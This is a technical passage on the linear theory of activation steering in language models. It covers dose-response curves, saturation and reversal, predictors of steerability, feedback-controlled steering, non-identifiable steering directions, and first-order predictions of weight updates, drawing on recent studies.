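A dose-response curve shows how the output changes with α. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, Joschka Braun measured such curves for Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-answer questions, each testing for one behaviour. One set tests for short-sightedness, for example by offering a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun recorded the hidden state at layer 13 on 250 questions, once with the matching answer attached and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the differences to get v. The tests used 500 other questions.

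A full measurement has five steps:

1. Compute v from one set of prompts and test it on another.
2. Run each test prompt at several strengths, including zero and negative ones. Braun used −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5.
3. Record m for every prompt, along with the total probability of the two answers.
4. Fit a line to m against α and compare its slope with ∇m(h)·v from a backward pass. Braun's "steerability" score is the slope of this line for the average m.
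5. Repeat with random vectors of the same length.

The random vectors matter because any large push changes the output somewhat. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares vectors that reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with ten random ones. On Gemma, the vectors for critical personas stood out from the random ones at a strength of 1,000 and most clearly at 2,000, while on Qwen some conditions already broke down at 500. Raw strengths are hard to compare across models, so it is better to report the length of αv as a percentage of the hidden state's length, as in the interpolation test.

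### Straight, saturating and reversing curves

A straight line with the predicted slope supports the linear description for that direction and that range of strengths. A flat start followed by a jump suggests a plateau. Curves that level off or turn around have several possible causes, and normalization alone can produce both shapes. In the two-dimensional RMSNorm example, the state (2, 1) has a logit difference of 0.76 and a gradient of about (0.20, −0.40). Adding α times the vector (0, −1) should raise m by 0.40 per unit of α:

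| α | Predicted m | True m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 4.81 | 0.80 |

The curve is nearly straight at first and peaks at α = 2, where the state points exactly along the readout direction. It then falls towards 0.57. That limit depends only on v, because the original state becomes negligible when the push is large enough. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a similar limit for transformers.

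A probability can reverse even when every logit is exactly linear in α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that multiplies the steered state directly by the output matrix. Write token i's logit as z_i + αc_i. Then

d log p_i / dα = c_i − Σ_j p_j c_j

The sum is the average slope, weighted by the current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with larger slopes, so this average rises. A token becomes more likely while its slope is above the average and less likely once the average exceeds it, so only the tokens with the largest slope keep gaining probability as α grows.

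Suppose "no", "yes" and "absolutely" have logits of 3, 1 and −3 at α = 0, with slopes of 0, 1 and 2. The probability of "yes" is 12% at α = 0, 58% at α = 3 and 12% again at α = 6, while the logit difference between "yes" and "no" rises linearly from −2 to 4. A fall in P(yes) is therefore not evidence against linearity. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, the total probability of all words for the target concept instead follows an S-shaped curve, and their experiments on eleven language models support the theory.

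Written answers can also reverse simply because the text becomes incoherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the expression of a trait peaks at low to moderate steering strengths, while coherence and relevance drop steadily towards zero as the strength increases.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows how such a collapse can corrupt a fitted curve. Pinto steered six models in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents. OLMo-2-7B's response as an agent rose to 0.995 at strength 30, then fell to about zero at 43, after its outputs had lost coherence. An S-shaped curve fitted to these points sloped downward and put the half-effect strength at 37, which implied that the agent needed a push about 20 units stronger than the chat model did. But the agent's measured response crossed one half at a strength 3.6 units lower than the chat model's.

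Measuring at a single strength can mislead even without a collapse. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the agent was 0.07 times the effect in chat at one strength and 1.11 times at another. All five model-vector combinations that Pinto scored had a ratio above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Llama's curve reached half its effect at a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent. A shift like this makes the effect on the agent look much weaker on the steep part of the curve, but makes no visible difference near the ceiling.

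### Which concepts respond

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens's accuracy to try to predict how well steering would work before doing any. This accuracy is how often the lens's top token at a given layer is the correct answer. Billa compared this accuracy with how much a difference-of-means vector raised the probability of a target answer. Across 24 concept families with two classes of answer each, a family's best lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, depending on the model. In five other families on Gemma-2-2B, the correlation across layers within a family was 0.72 to 0.87.

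Part of the first result comes from families that the lens cannot read at all, because steering does not work on them either. Among families with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 on three other models. Billa attributes the contrast to model size, but Qwen-1.5B, one of those three, is the smallest of the five. The result across layers partly reflects depth, since lens accuracy and steering effects both grow towards the output. Controlling for layer number leaves a pooled correlation of 0.51.

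Steering can fail at a layer where a probe is accurate. For sequences such as the days of the week, a nonlinear probe was over 90% accurate by layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but the lens detected nothing before layer 18, and steering at layer 13 did not make the target more likely. A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, so its accuracy did not show where steering would work. In another test, a push from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same method at layer 13 had no effect.

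Billa's explanation is that steering should fail if the vector, passed directly through the output head, does not favour the target word. But this test skips the later layers, as the logit lens does. The gradient includes them, so ∇m·v is the more direct predictor, and the two predictions should differ most far from the output. Refusal fits this objection, because steering it worked at the middle layer in Billa's demonstration on a small Llama model. The spider-to-ant swap described earlier also worked in the middle layers. The unsteerable cases are therefore failures of one kind of vector at particular layers, and another vector might succeed there.

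### Prompts that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can still have the opposite effect on many inputs. Braun's vectors lowered m on about a third of the test questions when they should have raised it, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Steering can backfire on some prompts even if the linear approximation holds on each one. Suppose m has a slope of 2 on two thirds of prompts and −1 on the rest. The average curve is a straight line with slope 1, although steering backfires on every third prompt. The gradient differs between prompts but may be constant along each push. Comparing each prompt's measured slope with its own gradient would distinguish differences between prompts from changes in the gradient along a push.

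Tan and colleagues, whose experiments Braun extended, traced part of the unreliability to models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" or "Yes". A vector that generally favours "Yes" helps when "Yes" is the matching answer and hurts when "No" is.

Braun found two properties of the training states that predict how well a behaviour will steer. The first is how closely the individual differences averaged to make v align in direction. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes v shorter. On average, the differences were about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with v would be the length of v divided by that length, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and under 0.25 for the least. The second property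 is separation, the gap between the two class means along v, measured in standard deviations.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the matching states + total variance of the opposite states)

Its correlation with the steering slope was 0.76, and 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer. The paper stresses that this is only a correlation.

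Some of that correlation may come from the vectors' lengths. The slope ∇m·v doubles when v doubles, so unless the vectors are rescaled to one length, a longer v has a steeper slope even when its direction is no better. Length cannot explain the wrong-way cases, however, because in a linear model it does not affect the sign of the slope. Braun found that agreement and separation both predict the share of wrong-way cases too, which is better evidence that direction matters.

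### A push that depends on the state

A fixed vector gives every hidden state the same push, whether or not it needs one. Skifstad and colleagues instead use feedback. At each layer they measure the component of the state along a concept direction v of length 1, compare it with a target β, and add

u = (β − v·h) G v

A state already on target gets no push. The matrix G accounts for how later layers will propagate the push. Skifstad and colleagues compute G with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory that balances distance from the target against the size of the push.

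G is calculated once, from each layer's Jacobian at an average state, and reused for every prompt. This is reasonable only if a layer's Jacobians are similar across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, a score that compares their dominant directions (1 means identical) reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. The score was around 0.5 in the middle layers, where steering is common, even for prompts on the same subject.

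The method cut toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14% to 0.12% on Llama-3-8B. A simpler feedback rule that does not use the Jacobians cut them to 0.80% and 0.66%, which suggests that the linear model helps. These results don't show that the linear model is accurate, because feedback at each layer corrects some of the errors from earlier layers. On Gemma, the text also became less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 8.95 to 12.26.

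### Many vectors, one effect

For one prompt and one pair of answers, only the part of v along the gradient has a first-order effect, which means many vectors have the same effect. With a gradient of (0.4, 0.3), for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−0.5, 2) both raise m by 0.4, although they point 104 degrees apart. Testing on more prompts narrows the choice only a little. Matching v's first-order effect on 500 prompts imposes at most 500 conditions, which leaves at least 3,596 dimensions free in a 4,096-dimensional hidden state.

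Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the argument from one logit difference to the whole vocabulary. If the Jacobian from the hidden state to the logits maps some direction to zero, adding that direction to v changes no logit to first order. Their evidence that such directions exist in real models is indirect. They found that Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But this does not show which directions affect the logits, and states from 200 prompts cannot vary in more than 199 directions anyway.

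In their behavioural tests, adding random perpendicular vectors hardly changed the scores that classifiers gave the steered text for traits such as formality and politeness, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen2.5-3B. But adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering with v had. The vectors were therefore interchangeable for the trait classifiers but not for the model's full output.

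Braun's results have the same pattern. Vectors computed from seven prompt formats had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average and mostly succeeded on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of formats.

Successful steering therefore shows that the output responds to some component of v. It does not show that the model stores the concept along v, or that v is the only direction that would work. Looking for the shortest vector that works, as DeepFool does, would single out the gradient direction, but that direction is different for each prompt.

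### Small changes to the weights

Training changes a decision by moving the weights θ, and the first-order formula has the same form:

m(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ m(x; θ) + ∇_θ m(x; θ)·Δθ

Suppose the model takes one gradient step with learning rate η on a prompt x′ whose correct answer is "yes". If p is the two-way probability of "yes" on that prompt and the loss is −log p, the step is

Δθ = η (1 − p) ∇_θ m(x′)

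so the predicted change on any prompt x is

Δm(x) ≈ η (1 − p) K(x, x′)
K(x, x′) = ∇_θ m(x)·∇_θ m(x′)

The factor 1 − p is the model's remaining error on x′, and K measures how strongly training on x′ affects the model's answer on x. With η = 0.001, p = 0.77 and K = 500, m rises by about 0.12. If K is negative, the same step moves the answer on x towards "no".

A weight update that makes an answer more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after a prompt where that answer is wrong. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) compared the gradients for facts and their negations, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not". For the log probability of the same answer word, the two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 in Qwen3-4B. To first order, a gradient step that makes "Paris" more likely after the first prompt therefore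 also makes it more likely after the second. Part of this similarity is expected, because the gradients include the output matrix, where both prompts use the same weights for "Paris".

### Why very wide networks stay linear

In a sufficiently wide network, K barely changes during training, so the first-order formula can stay accurate from beginning to end. A small example shows the mechanism. Let a network with n hidden units compute

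m = (a_1w_1 + … + a_nw_n) / √n

for a fixed input, with random starting weights of size about 1. Here K is Σ(a_i² + w_i²)/n, which is about 2 at any width. Moving the weights by t times the gradient gives exactly

new m = m + tK + t²m/n

The last term is the error in the first-order prediction, and it shrinks as 1/n. With m = 1, K = 2 and t = 0.5, the prediction is 2, and the true value is 2.25 for one unit but 2.00025 for a thousand. In the wide network, many tiny changes together have the same effect, so no single weight moves far enough to change the gradient much. Jacot and colleagues introduced K as the neural tangent kernel in 2018, and researchers call training in this regime "lazy".

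Ordinary networks leave the lazy regime because they have limited width, many layers, and long training runs with large steps. The error term in the example comes from the product of the changes in a and w, and more layers add more such products. If K stayed constant, the network would only reweight the features supplied by its random starting weights and never learn new ones, which is much of the purpose of training. The small transformer that developed a linear truth direction during training could not have done so with fixed gradients. Fine-tuning starts from useful features and usually moves the weights less, so a linear prediction is more plausible there, though it still needs testing.

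### A test on Qwen3-4B

Chang and colleagues tested single updates on 100 facts. For each fact, they computed the gradient g of the correct answer's logit with respect to the weights of layer 10 and moved those weights a distance η along it. The predicted rise in the logit is η‖g‖. They then fitted a line to the actual changes against the predicted ones:

| Step size η | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
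| 0.00001 | 0.97 | > 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | > 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | > 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The prediction is good up to a step of 0.01 and nearly useless at 0.1. It falls short by about 1% at 0.001 and 11% at 0.01. A quadratic error would produce this pattern, because its size relative to the prediction is proportional to the step. At 0.1, a quadratic error alone would give a shortfall of about 110%, or a slope just below zero. The measured slope is 0.21, so higher-order terms also matter at that step.

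These step sizes are total distances in weight space, not learning rates. If the gradient has length 50, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.0002 moves the weights by 0.01. A fine-tuning run takes many steps. Even if each step is small enough for a freshly computed gradient to predict its effect, the gradient at the start may not predict their combined effect.

The test also favours the linear prediction, because each update follows the direction in which the measured logit rises fastest. On a different prompt, K may be small, and curvature can then outweigh the predicted change at a much shorter step. A quick check is to repeat the update at half the size. If the error is mainly quadratic, it should fall to about a quarter.
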